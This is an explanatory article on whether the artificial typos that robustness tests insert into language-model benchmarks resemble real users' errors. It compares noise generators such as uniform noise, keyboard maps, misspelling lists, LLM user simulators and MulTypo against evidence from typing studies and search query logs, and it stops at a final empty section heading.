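# Whether synthetic input noise matches the errors real users make

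## What a noise test measures and what counts as a user error

People make errors when they type questions to a language model, and robustness tests try to estimate how much those errors hurt the model's performance. In the usual test, a program inserts artificial typos into a benchmark of clean questions, and the researcher reports how far the model's score falls. Researchers call such a deliberate change a "perturbation", and they call errors inserted by a program or a model "synthetic noise". Whether the result applies to real users depends on how closely the artificial typos resemble human errors, in appearance or in effect.

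An invented request to a chatbot illustrates the gap:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | Can you explain why my landlord won't return my deposit? I definitely paid it. |
| Uniform noise | Cqn you expzlain why my landlrd wno't return my depoist? I defwinitely pad it. |
| Plausible human errors | can u explain why my landlord wont return my deposit i definately paid it |

To add uniform noise, the program chooses the place, the kind of edit and the new character at random, with every option equally likely. Here it made seven edits in a sentence of 78 characters, while the human version differs from the clean one by eight edits. The token edit rate, which is the share of words and punctuation marks that a corrector would have to change, is seven of 16 for both. The two texts are about equally noisy by these counts, but the random edits damage "explain", "landlord", "deposit" and "paid",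 four words central to the request that the human version leaves intact.

### The steps of a test

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, set out the procedure for multiple-choice questions. Each item has a question q, a set of answer choices C, a correct answer y and sometimes a supporting passage S. The model answers the clean items, which gives a baseline score. A perturbation function P then rewrites every question, and the same model answers again:

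degradation = score on (q, C, y, S) − score on (P(q), C, y, S)

Kodavali and Singh use three versions of P, each of which generates errors by a rule. One mistypes characters in randomly chosen words, one doubles a letter, and one drops a letter. Each is applied to 10%, 30% and 50% of the words in a question, giving nine corrupted copies of each benchmark. A test's perturbation rate is the share of the text it corrupts, and a degradation curve plots degradation against that rate.

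The answer choices stay clean in these nine copies. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, also keep them clean in Korean examination questions, so that a lower score reflects difficulty understanding the question rather than a separate difficulty caused by garbled answer choices.

### Kinds of error

Most noise programs build their typos from four edits. Insertion adds a character ("landllord"), deletion drops one ("landlrd"), substitution replaces one ("lamdlord"), and transposition swaps two neighbours ("lnadlord"). The list comes from early work on spelling correction. In *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors*, Damerau (1964) assumed that a word missing from the dictionary contained at most one of these edits, and his method correctly identified over 95% of such errors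 in a trial on garbled text. What people write gives the assumption some support. In *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text*, Kukich (1992) credits Damerau with finding that about 80% of misspelled words contain a single edit.

Edits show how the letters changed but not why. A slip is a typing error by someone who knows the correct form, such as "teh" for "the". A misspelling comes from someone who does not know or recall the correct form, and it often follows the sound of the word, as in Kukich's example "nacherly" for "naturally". A noise program can partly imitate slips with a map of the keyboard. But a program that picks edits at random will almost never produce "nacherly", which is five edits away from "naturally". Researchers cannot always tell slips from misspellings. As Kukich points out, "recieve" could come from a false belief about spelling or from two keys struck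 in the wrong order.

Either cause can produce a non-word, such as "landlrd", or a real-word error, which is a valid word in place of the intended one. Kukich gives the examples "form" for "from" and "see you in five minuets". In the invented request, a random deletion turned "paid" into "pad". Detecting a real-word error requires context, because a dictionary lookup catches only non-words.

The "u" in the human version is harder to classify, since its writer presumably knew how to spell "you" and hit the intended key. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, found no agreed definition of a misspelling in linguistics or in computing, and they use the word for both intentional and unintentional forms. They report that sociolinguists prefer the term "spelling variation", because a writer may choose a form to mark a group identity, represent a dialect or get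 past a censor. When testing a language model, it makes sense to count these deliberate forms as user errors in a broad sense, because the model receives a string that the clean benchmark does not contain, whatever the writer intended. It also makes sense to count them separately, because a model of typing slips will not generate them.

Sperduti and Moreo also classify errors by origin. A natural error is one that a person made while writing and that remains in its original text. A synthetic error comes from an algorithm. A hybrid error is an attested misspelling that a program takes from a list and inserts into a clean sentence. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) calls substitutions of this hybrid type, drawn from a dictionary of real spelling errors, "human-like noise", but only the spellings come from people. The program still determines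 which sentences get errors and how many each one gets.

### Realistic text and realistic loss

Discussions of realism often fail to separate whether the corrupted text looks like users' text from whether the measured drop in performance equals the drop that users' own errors cause.

Synthetic noise can lower a model's score as much as users' errors do without resembling them. Suppose that users' errors lower a model's score on some task by three points, while uniform noise lowers it by one point at a low rate and fifteen at a high one. If the drop grows smoothly with the rate, uniform noise lowers the score by exactly three points at some rate in between, although no reader would mistake the result for a user's message. Finding this rate requires knowing the three-point figure beforehand, and the rate may not carry over to another model or task. Noise can also resemble users' errors but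 lower the score by a different amount. For example, if a program put realistic typos only into "the" and "my", the measured drop could be far smaller than the one users' errors cause.

Text can look strange without lowering a model's accuracy much. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that models can tolerate even severe perturbations that break a text into single characters for the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. In Lee and Lee's Korean tests, deleting spaces left accuracy close to the clean baseline even at the highest rate, though they regard the resulting text as disruptive for human readers. Errors inside syllables lowered one model's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

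Research on search engines shows the same separation. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested programs that imitate searchers' clicks, measuring how easily a classifier could tell their sessions from real ones and whether they ranked ten artificial retrieval systems in the same order as relevance judgments did. On one query log, the classifier detected two of the programs about equally well (0.910 and 0.919, where 0.5 is chance), but their rank correlations with the correct order were 0.82 and 0.07. Over 48 runs, the classifier's score had almost no relation to the quality of the ranking (r = 0.09). How far down the results page the clicks reached was a better predictor. Programs that were closer to real users on this measure tended to rank systems more accurately (r = −0.43 between the mismatch in click depth and the agreement with relevance judgments). These figures do not transfer to typos,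 but they suggest asking which features of an error drive the loss before asking whether the text looks human.

Some researchers only want to know which of two models copes better with noise, which is easier to measure than the size of each model's loss. If the noise overstates both losses by four points, the gap between them is still right. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much error cancels in this way when six language models stand in for survey respondents in 12 countries. Errors common to all six models accounted for 58% of the error variance, and 65% of that common part was constant across countries, so it cancelled out when two countries were compared. However, the average error fell only from 0.199 for single countries to 0.166 for comparisons. Cancellation is probably also partial when models are ranked using unrealistic noise.

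### Number, kind and place

How much noise degrades a model's performance depends on the number, kind and position of the errors. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested three models of the time on several kinds of noise. They set the amount of noise by word error rate, the number of word-level changes divided by the number of words in the clean text. At similar rates, simulated scanning errors did more damage than simulated speech-recognition errors, and grammatical mistakes did the least. Wang and colleagues suggest that scanning errors do more damage because they break words into unfamiliar pieces, whereas speech recognisers mostly output whole words.

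The effect of a typo depends on how important the misspelled word is to the query, but a perturbation rate counts a typo in "landlord" the same as one in "my". *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) examined search models that turn queries and documents into vectors and match them. When the misspelled word mattered little to the query, deleting it worked very well. For more important words, deletion became so harmful that keeping the typo was better.

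### Why "10% noise" has no fixed meaning

The number of errors looks like the easy part, since every test states a rate. But the rates count different things. Suppose a program alters each character independently with probability p. A word of n letters escapes with probability (1 − p)^n, so the program touches it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each character has an independent 10% chance of being corrupted, a five-letter word has a 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, chance of containing at least one error. A test at "10%" noise therefore damages about two in five words of that length. Kukich makes the same conversion for a lower rate, equating one error per 100 characters with roughly one per 20 five-letter words.

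In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA*, Okewunmi, James and Fajemila (2025) wrote 50 questions in Yorùbá, a tonal language with over 40 million speakers, and measured noise by the share of characters corrupted, from 10% to 40%. The errors were synthetic. Most were keyboard noise, which replaced or added characters based on which keys are adjacent. The rest were swaps of neighbouring characters and, in a mixed condition, symbols such as "3" for "e". Three random variants of each question for each combination of error type and rate produced 2,400 questions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered them, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also graded comprehension from 1 to 5.

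| Characters altered | Five-letter words touched (calculated) | Comprehension, range over three models | Refusals, range over three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 4.8–4.9 | 0.4–1.0% |
| 20% | 67% | 4.2–4.5 | 2.5–8.4% |
| 30% | 83% | 3.1–3.4 | 13.4–29.4% |
| 40% | 92% | 2.1–2.3 | 35.0–59.1% |

The second column is a close approximation. Okewunmi and colleagues describe the alterations as independent, but their program picks a fixed number of positions, p times the length of the text, rounded down. In an 80-character question at 10%, fixing the number raises the share of five-letter words touched from 41.0% to 41.8%.

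Their main result is a drop of more than 50% in GPT-4o's comprehension at 40% noise, a level at which more than nine in ten five-letter words contain an error. At 10% noise, about two in five such words contain an error, and all three models still score close to the maximum. Even 10% is high compared with the error rates in typing studies. Kukich cites a 1983 study in which novice typists averaged errors in 3.2% of characters. The steep drop in comprehension may therefore occur at noise levels well above what users produce, at least for slips.

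The type of error matters here as well. Replacing characters did the most harm and inserting them did little, and when Okewunmi and colleagues ran the same procedure on English translations of the questions, scores stayed high. They acknowledge that synthetic errors may miss the complexity of real ones. Their own account of Yorùbá shows one omission. People often type the language without its diacritics, the marks that distinguish "ogun" (war) from "ogún" (twenty), yet none of the error types is designed to remove them. The study also scores each answer to a noisy question by its similarity to the model's own answer to the clean question. This measures how much the answer changed, not whether it is correct, so a model that repeats a wrong answer scores well.

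Kodavali and Singh's 10% is a much milder test because it is a share of words rather than characters. A program working character by character would alter one five-letter word in ten at p of about 2%. Their harshest setting, half of all words, corresponds to p of about 13%, which is below the second-mildest setting in the Yorùbá study. The altered words also change less. Doubling or dropping a letter is one edit per word, while at p = 0.40 a five-letter word has two altered characters on average.

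Other tests use different units. Wang and colleagues' word error rate does not measure how badly a word is damaged, and some of their typos alter up to three characters in a word. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, 10% is an intensity level for inserting stray punctuation marks. Lee and Lee's rate is a share of Korean syllables, or a share of spaces when they delete spaces. A Korean syllable is one character on the screen but usually takes two or three letters to type, so one wrong letter in 25% of syllables is an error in roughly 8% to 13% of letters.

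Whole messages are the coarsest unit for counting errors. If 1% of characters are wrong, independently of each other, then 5% of five-letter words contain an error, and so do 53% of messages made up of 15 such words. "1% noise" and "half of all messages contain a typo" can therefore describe the same text. But independence is often an unrealistic assumption for real users, because some writers are far more careless than others. If half the messages have no errors and the other half have errors in 2% of characters, the average is still 1%, but only 39% of messages contain an error. Calculating the character error rate from the share of affected messages therefore requires some idea of how unevenly the errors are distributed.

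## How noise generators choose their errors

A noise generator is the program or language model that determines which errors a test contains, while the perturbation rate sets how many. Every generator is based on an assumption, often unstated, about how users make errors.

### Uniform noise

The simplest generator needs only clean text. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, used one to prepare translation systems for misspelled input. For each word, their program makes no change with probability 60% and applies each of four edits with probability 10%: deleting a character, inserting one, replacing one, or swapping two adjacent characters. These edits can turn "whale" into "whle", "wxhale", "whalz" or "wahle", respectively. Every position in the word is equally likely to be edited, except that swaps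 leave out the first and last letters. One-letter words stay intact.

If this noise matched users' errors, people would be about equally likely to go wrong anywhere in a word, and could replace any letter with any other. A program that replaces an "n" with one of the 25 other letters at random picks a neighboring key, "b" or "m", only 8% of the time. Karpukhin and colleagues used their noise to make a model less sensitive to spelling, not to imitate users, and they tested the model on misspellings collected from people. The same noise would need more justification in a test, where it has to represent users' errors rather than just help the model.

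Researchers can also take uniform noise from a software library such as nlpaug. By default, its random-character tool alters 30% of the words in a text and 30% of the characters in each of those words, which is two or three letters in an eight-letter word. It skips words of fewer than four letters. A researcher who keeps these defaults has not chosen an error rate for any group of users. The documentation gives the example of someone typing "o" for "i". Those keys are next to each other, but the tool doesn't take keyboard layout into account and makes that error no more often than any other.

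### Keyboard noise

A keyboard map removes the most obvious oddity of uniform noise by limiting substitutions to adjacent keys. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) replaced one letter in each word with a letter from an adjacent key, so that "noise" became "noide". They used the traditional keyboards for French, German and Czech. The program still picks which letter to replace at random, then picks one of its neighbours. This models a user who knows the correct spelling but hits the key next to the right one. nlpaug includes a keyboard noise tool and cites Belinkov and Bisk's paper in its source code.

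The map doesn't show how often people miss a key or in which words. Belinkov and Bisk put an error into every word, which makes a useful stress test but not a plausible message. They also tried three kinds of scrambling. One swaps two letters inside a word ("nosie"), which they describe as common in fast typing. The others shuffle the middle letters ("nisoe") or the whole word ("iones"). The idea for these two came from an internet meme about how easily people read scrambled words, so they test a claim about reading and have little to do with typing.

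### Lists of misspellings

To produce misspellings such as "definately", which a keyboard map can't generate, a program can look words up in a list of errors that people have made. Belinkov and Bisk built such lists from Wikipedia edits for French, from Wikipedia edits and learners' writing for German, and from essays by non-native speakers for Czech. Their program replaces every word in a clean text that has a listed error. Listed words have 2.5 to 2.7 errors each on average, and the program picks among them with equal probability.

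Belinkov and Bisk call the result natural noise, as do Karpukhin and colleagues, who used the same method. It is hybrid noise in Sperduti and Moreo's terms. Picking misspellings with equal probability also makes the noise less natural, because it ignores how often people make each error. If thousands of people misspell a word one way and one person misspells it another way, the program uses both misspellings equally often.

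The list also determines which words can contain errors. Belinkov and Bisk's German list covers only 1,344 words, but common words recur so often that the program could replace 40% of the words in the German test text. Among words of more than four letters, it could replace 25%. Short, common words therefore receive a disproportionate share of the errors, although writers have more chances to make a mistake in longer words.

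Incomplete lists of errors also make the actual error rate lower than the stated one. When Karpukhin and colleagues set the probability of an error at 25% per word, their program changed only 13% of the words in the French text, 10% in the German and 6% in the Czech, because its lists had no errors for the other words it selected.

An error list also reflects the kinds of mistakes its contributors tend to make. Most of the French edits concerned accents, confused homophones and verb endings. Homophone and verb-ending errors depend on the sentence, so an error taken from a Wikipedia article may be inserted where no writer would make it. Using the Czech list assumes that users make the same kinds of errors as language learners.

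Some toolkits combine these methods. In their 2024 tests, Wang and colleagues generated typos in three ways with equal probability, using a list of more than 13,000 groups of common misspellings, keyboard errors or random replacement. They wanted a diverse mix, which does keep a test from relying wholly on one wrong assumption. But equal shares imply that a third of users' typos are random letters, and no count of users' errors supports that.

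*Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* used a similar mix of keyboard errors and listed misspellings for search questions. For "committee", the keyboard tool gives "comnittee" and the list gives "comittee". Each word had a 20% chance of an error, so a six-word question, about the average length in one of the two datasets, had a 74% chance (1 − 0.8^6) of at least one typo.

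### Language models told to type carelessly

A language model can also write the errors itself, mostly in user simulators, where it plays the user in a conversation with an assistant. The model writes each new message based on a description of the user and the conversation so far. Unlike the generators above, it does not corrupt an existing text, so there is usually no clean version of the message to measure degradation against.

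In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants by having them talk to simulated users. One of their personas types "quickly and carelessly". They instructed the model playing it to swap, drop and double letters and miss spaces in "roughly 1 in 5 words". They also told it to use phonetic shortcuts, leave out punctuation and not correct itself.

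Suh and colleagues give no count of users' errors to support the rate of one word in five. For five-letter words, it corresponds to errors in about 4.4% of characters, which is more than the 3.2% that Kukich cites for novice typists. The instruction also doesn't guarantee that the model will produce this rate, because the model would have to keep count as it writes, whereas a rule-based program stops when it reaches its target. A researcher therefore has to measure the actual rate in the model's output.

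The first message in each of these conversations came from WildChat, a collection of people's real conversations with chatbots, so any typos in it were natural. Synthetic errors started with the second message.

Other simulators specify the amount of noise even less precisely. The prompt in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) tells the model that people can make typos but that it "should not overdo these things". *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) gives each persona an on/off setting for a "digital dialect" with typos and no capitals. The user profiles in *SimulatorArena* (2025) record whether someone often misspells words. In each case, the model has to decide how often errors occur, and the simulator assumes that the result matches how real careless typists write.

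Leaving errors entirely to the model does not seem to work either. *TRACER* (2026) lists a lack of typos among the cues that revealed simulated users as non-human.

The alternative is to train the simulator on what people wrote, as Suh and colleagues did with the users' side of WildChat. An assistant trained with that simulator beat one trained with the personas in 58.5% of comparisons on a benchmark of real users' tasks. The personas, including the careless typist, added little. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of comparisons (± 2.8 points) against one trained without them. Both results concern the simulated user's behaviour as a whole, so they do not show whether the fine-tuned simulator makes more realistic typos.

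### MulTypo step by step

A prompt hides its settings inside the model, but a rule-based program has to state them, and a reader can then check each one. The most detailed example is MulTypo, a keyboard generator for 12 languages that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, designed to imitate human typing. It works as follows:

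1. The program multiplies the number of words in the text by the chosen rate and rounds the result. This is the number of typos to insert.
2. It draws a word with probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. It rejects one-letter words and anything containing a number, whether in digits or in words such as "three" and "million".
3. It draws a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, so the program never picks it. The second letter has a weight of 0.1 and the last a weight of 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between.
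4. It draws an edit: insertion with probability 15.25%, and replacement, deletion or transposition with probability 28.25% each. A replacement comes from the key immediately to the left or right in the same row. An insertion adds a neighbouring key after the correct letter. A transposition swaps two adjacent letters, but only if a touch typist would use different hands for them.
5. If the edit is invalid or leaves the word unchanged, the program tries another. After a successful edit it halves the word's weight, so that errors spread out, and returns to step 2 until it reaches the target or runs out of attempts.

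At a rate of 20%, the program inserts two typos into the ten-word sentence "My landlord kept three hundred dollars from my deposit yesterday." It cannot alter "three" or "hundred." Each of the other eight words has a chance equal to the square root of its length divided by the sum of those square roots, which is 17.95. "Landlord" therefore has a chance of 2.83/17.95, or 15.8%, and each "my" has a chance of 7.9%.

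Suppose the program draws "landlord". The position weights add up to 1.05, so the "r" has a chance of 17.5%, against 9.5% for the "a" near the start. If it draws the "r" and a replacement, the new letter must be "e" or "t", and one possible result is "landlotd". The weight of "landlord" now drops by half, which raises the chance of "deposit" from 14.7% to 16.0%. Suppose "deposit" comes next, with a transposition at the "o". Swapping "o" and "s" is valid, because the right hand types one and the left hand the other. Swapping "p" and "o" is not, because the right hand types both. The output is:

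"My landlotd kept three hundred dollars from my depsoit yesterday"

Another draw could have turned "from" into "form". Nothing in the procedure prevents real-word errors, although it produces them only by accident.

### Which settings come from data

Research on typing supplies the direction of most of these settings, and Zhao and colleagues supplied the numbers.

| Setting | Finding cited | What Zhao and colleagues chose |
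|---|---|---|
| Choice of word | Longer words attract more typos | Square root of length |
| Position | Errors at the start of a word are rare | Weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Replacement key | Sideways misses are the more common kind | Sideways misses only |
| Transposition | Swaps occur particularly between hands | Swaps between hands only |
| Kind of edit | Insertions are less common than other edits | 15.25% and 28.25% |
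| Numbers | None | No typos in numbers |

MulTypo turns tendencies in where typos occur, which key replaces the intended one and which letters are transposed into absolute rules. It only transposes letters typed by different hands, so it can never produce "graet" for "great", because the left hand types both "e" and "a". Scaling typos with the square root of word length is also a choice. An eight-letter word attracts only twice as many typos as a two-letter word in MulTypo, but it would attract about four times as many if every letter carried the same small risk. Zhao and colleagues exclude numbers because a typo there could change the question itself, and they acknowledge that this makes the noise slightly less realistic.

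The MulTypo paper cites *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?* (Baba and Suzuki, 2012) for the shares of its four edits. Baba and Suzuki recorded the keystrokes of online workers writing about pictures, and extracted 44,104 English errors the workers fixed with the backspace key. They compared these with 10,608 errors from published lists of common misspellings, which represent the errors writers fail to notice. Substitutions dominated the errors people fixed, while deletions were the most common kind in the lists. MulTypo gives substitutions and deletions equal shares, which matches neither group.

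The difference between the two groups matters more than the exact percentages, because a chatbot receives only the errors that users leave uncorrected. Workers often dropped the first letter of a word, but they usually noticed. The errors in the lists tended to fall in the middle of words. MulTypo's rule of not changing the first letter therefore suits finished text, but its preference for the last letter does not. The lists also contain many wrong vowels, such as "visable" for "visible", and double letters typed only once, such as "tomorow". MulTypo can produce "tomorow" by deletion, but it can't produce "visable", because "a" is far from "i" on the keyboard.

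This is a problem for keyboard noise in general, because it suggests that people catch many of the slips such noise imitates before they press "send". But the comparison has weaknesses, since the lists come from different writers than the keystrokes and count each misspelling once, however often people make it. The lists show which kinds of error can go uncorrected, but not how common each kind is in a message.

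MulTypo also probably spreads its typos more evenly than people do. At a rate of 10%, every ten-word message gets one typo and every four-word message gets none, whereas real users range from careful to careless. It also assumes a physical keyboard. Zhao and colleagues note that touchscreens and autocorrection produce different errors, so MulTypo's noise doesn't represent people who type their questions on a phone.

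Naming the generator does not fully identify the noise. The released software, cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, allows both vertical and horizontal misses, describes insertion as an accidental double press, and lets the user change the proportion of each type of edit. At a rate of 25%, its sample output has typos in four of ten words. The sample may be only an illustration, but the mismatch is a reason to count the typos in a corrupted benchmark before reporting a rate.

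### Do the typos look natural?

Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge whether MulTypo's errors looked natural. For each language, they took 30 sentences from a translation benchmark and corrupted 15 with MulTypo and 15 with a baseline that makes the same four edits but ignores the keyboard. At least 15 people per language, and 28 for English, marked each sentence as natural or unnatural. Zhao and colleagues also gave the task to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten times per sentence. The table shows the average number of sentences judged natural in five of the 12 languages.

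| Language | People, MulTypo | People, baseline | Gemini, MulTypo | Gemini, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.00 | 4.79 | 13.50 | 7.20 |
| Armenian | 10.20 | 4.87 | 12.20 | 0.60 |
| Hindi | 9.40 | 6.67 | 10.20 | 3.00 |
| Tamil | 6.13 | 5.07 | 5.90 | 4.40 |
| Arabic | 6.00 | 6.60 | 7.10 | 6.70 |

The human scores are out of 15 sentences. Zhao and colleagues describe Gemini's scores as counts out of ten runs, but some exceed ten, so they are presumably also out of 15. People preferred MulTypo by a statistically significant margin in every language except Arabic, where the baseline scored slightly higher. Gemini's scores favoured MulTypo in all 12 languages, though the difference in Arabic was again not significant.

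In English, people accepted two thirds of MulTypo's sentences as natural and one third of the baseline's. But the instructions helped MulTypo. They defined natural typos as mistakes that people might realistically make on a physical keyboard, and their example was errors involving the layout or adjacent keys, which is how MulTypo differs from the baseline. The test therefore shows that people can recognise keyboard slips when told to look for them, but it is weaker evidence that they would have found the same sentences natural without the hint. Gemini received the same instructions, and its ten runs can't be counted as independent opinions because they all came from one model.

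Each system corrupted 10% of the words in five sentences, 40% in five and 70% in five, so two thirds of the judgments were of text with far more typos than most people would send. Raters found both systems less natural as the rate rose, so an average over the three rates is weak evidence of how either system would do at the rates typical of real messages.

Plausibility is also a weaker standard than accuracy. A rater can tell whether "landlotd" looks like a slip, but not whether users make such slips more often than they write "definately" or leave out an apostrophe. None of the 30 sentences contained typos that people had really made, so nobody knows what score genuine errors would have received. Raters accepted ten of MulTypo's 15 English sentences, which would be as good as possible if they accepted genuine typos at the same rate. If they accepted every genuine typo, a third of MulTypo's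 sentences would still be recognizably artificial.

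## What search query logs show

Search engine query logs record what users type in the search box, so they provide plenty of data for measuring how often people make each kind of typo. If someone mistypes a query, gets poor results and tries again, the log contains both the error and the user's own correction.

### Mining typos from a log

Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021), in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, collected typos this way at the software company HubSpot, whose customers search its product for contacts, companies and documents. They looked for similar queries that the same user sent within a window of ten. A pair counted as a typo and its correction if it passed these tests, among others:

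- The two queries are one edit apart.
- The correct query is at least 15 times as popular as the typo.
- Every word of the correct query is in a list of names and English words, or among the 1,500 most popular words in the log.
- The typo contains at least one unknown word.
- The typo is not the beginning of the correct query, which rules out "jac" and "jack".
- The typo does not contain the correct query, which rules out "jimmy" and "jim".

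This procedure produced about 195,000 distinct pairs from 94 million queries. People made these errors, but rules decided which pairs counted as errors. The number of pairs does not measure how often users make mistakes, because the tests discard every doubtful case.

Kuznetsov and Urdiales then measured the kind of edit in each pair, its position and the characters involved. They calculated position by dividing the place of the first differing character by the length of the correct query. Typos became more frequent towards the end of the string. HubSpot queries average 1.4 words, so the end of the string is usually close to the end of a long word or name. This gives some support to MulTypo, which also puts more typos in later letters. But Baba and Suzuki found that people notice errors more readily at the edges of words, so a collection of self-corrected queries may contain too many errors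 near the end.

Kuznetsov and Urdiales built a character confusion table from users' substitutions. For each intended character, the table gives the probability of every wrong character that users typed in its place. Neighbouring keys have high probabilities, but so do some letters that sound alike. A generator that uses the table can therefore produce some misspellings that a generator based on a keyboard map cannot.

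Kuznetsov and Urdiales's own generator draws the type of edit, its position and the new character from these measured frequencies, and adds one typo per query on average. They describe the resulting synthetic noise as far from perfect. For example, the letter people insert by accident depends on the letters on both sides of it, and the generator does not account for this.

### Comparing the kinds of edit

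The edit shares allow a simple check of the generators' assumptions.

| Edit | HubSpot log | Uniform noise | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 32.74% | 25% | 15.25% |
| Substitution | 38.80% | 25% | 28.25% |
| Deletion | 17.67% | 25% | 28.25% |
| Transposition | 10.79% | 25% | 28.25% |
| Distance from the log | – | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two columns, which equals the share of typos that would have to change type for the two mixes to match. For uniform noise, which gives every type of edit the same share, it is (7.74 + 13.80 + 7.33 + 14.21)/2, or about 22%. For MulTypo it is about 28%. Raters found MulTypo's typos more natural, but its mix of edits is further from this log than that of uniform noise. The distance doesn't account for which letters change, where MulTypo's keyboard map should have an advantage over random letters.

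The mining tests are unlikely to explain this result. They remove deletions of a query's last letter and insertions at its start or end. Putting the insertions back would move the log even further from MulTypo, which makes few of them. Putting the deletions back would bring the log closer to MulTypo, but it would take about 151,000 of them to make MulTypo the closer of the two. That is more than four times the 34,580 deletions in the data, which is implausible for errors at a single position.

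The counting method probably matters more. Kuznetsov and Urdiales counted distinct pairs, so a typo that a thousand people make has the same weight as one that a single person makes. This favours insertions and substitutions, because there are many more ways to make them. The word "landlord" allows eight deletions and seven transpositions, but 200 substitutions and more than 200 insertions.

A table in *Spelling correction as an iterative process* (Cucerzan and Brill, 2004) shows how large the effect can be. It lists 17 variants of "albert einstein" from a web query log, with the number of times users typed each one. Thirteen are one edit away from the correct name, including six insertions and only one transposition, "albert einstien". But users typed the transposition 525 times, which is 83% of the 635 queries with a single edit, while the six insertions together account for 7%. HubSpot's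 popularity test would have excluded "einstien", because the correct name is only nine times as common. One name cannot represent all searches, but transpositions could be much more common in HubSpot's traffic than the 10.79% figure suggests.

### Checking the shares against keystrokes

Typing studies count every occurrence of an error and help test whether the device explains HubSpot's unusual mix. For *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to a typing-test website to copy 15 English sentences each. They analysed the typing of 168,960 volunteers, nearly all on desktop or laptop keyboards. For a sample of 783 people, they classified the errors, including those the typists later fixed. Substitutions were the most frequent at 1.65%, followed by omissions (0.80%) and insertions (0.67%).

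Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, repeated the test with 37,370 volunteers on phones. They classified only the errors that remained in the finished sentences. Of these errors, 55.6% were substitutions, 33.3% omissions and 11.1% insertions.

A third count comes from questions that people wrote themselves. In *Embedding-based Query Spelling Correction* (2024), Zelch, Lahmann and Hagen manually checked 200 questions from ANTIQUE, a search benchmark, and found 63 errors in 53 of them, including "rabit" in "how can i keep my rabit indoors".

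Neither typing study has a category for transpositions, so swapped letters must be counted as other kinds of edits. The next table therefore excludes transpositions for every source that counts them separately and rescales the remaining edits to total 100%.

| Errors counted | Insertion | Substitution | Deletion | Distance to uniform noise | Distance to MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HubSpot log, distinct pairs | 36.7% | 43.5% | 19.8% | 0.14 | 0.20 |
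| Desktop typing, fixed and unfixed | 21.5% | 52.9% | 25.6% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Phone typing, unfixed | 11.1% | 55.6% | 33.3% | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| ANTIQUE questions, 27 edits | 18.5% | 29.6% | 51.9% | 0.19 | 0.12 |

MulTypo is closer than uniform noise in every row except HubSpot's. The HubSpot log is the outlier, mainly because it has many insertions. The device does not explain them, since people make fewer insertions on both desktops and phones. Typing skill might explain a little. Insertions were 27% of the errors among the fastest tenth of desktop typists and 14% among the slowest tenth, so a log of practised office workers should contain more of them. But even 27% is well below HubSpot's 37%. The more likely causes are that the HubSpot figures count distinct pairs and include only errors that users noticed.

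These data don't establish that MulTypo has the right mix of edits. The typing tests kept the correct sentence on the screen, so they mostly recorded slips rather than misspellings, and the ANTIQUE row contains only 27 edits. MulTypo also seems to make too many transpositions, which are 28.25% of its edits, compared with 10.79% of the HubSpot pairs and four of the 31 letter edits in ANTIQUE (13%).

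About half of the errors in ANTIQUE do not fit the four kinds of letter edit. Thirteen are missing or extra spaces, and 19 involve special characters, mostly apostrophes. Some of these may not be user errors, because Zelch and colleagues think that software probably removed the apostrophes from strings such as "don t" before storing the questions. Anyone who measures an error profile from logs therefore first has to find out what the interface does to the text.

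### Errors that users never notice

A log of self-corrections contains only errors that users noticed. In Cucerzan and Brill's set of successive queries, for example, someone typed "carrabean nooms" and then "carrabean rooms", fixing the slip but not the misspelling of "Caribbean". HubSpot's tests would probably reject this pair, since "carrabean" is unlikely to be on a list of known words. If they accepted it, they would record "nooms" as an error and "carrabean" as correct.

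Writers often overlook deletions, which may be why deletions have a smaller share in the HubSpot log than in any other row of the table. Baba and Suzuki found that wrong letters also tend to go uncorrected if they look like the right ones, as in "yoqa" for "yoga". Poor search results can alert users to an error they missed, but users have no reason to retype the query if the search engine silently corrects it or finds the right page anyway.

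Real-word errors are missing for a different reason, because HubSpot's tests exclude errors where the typed word and the intended word are both in the dictionary. Cucerzan and Brill give the example of "golf war" for "gulf war", which the tests exclude even if the user corrects it.

Researchers can find unnoticed errors by having people check a random sample of queries, but the checkers have to guess what the user meant. Cucerzan and Brill's annotators, for example, changed "gogle" to "goggle" where "google" was just as reasonable. Clicks can also help show what the user meant. In *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries*, Garg, Tandon and colleagues (2026) matched misspelled queries at Amazon with the song, artist or other entry that the user eventually chose. This method doesn't require users to retype their queries, but it misses searches in which the error kept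 the user from finding the right entry.

### What log-based noise adds in training

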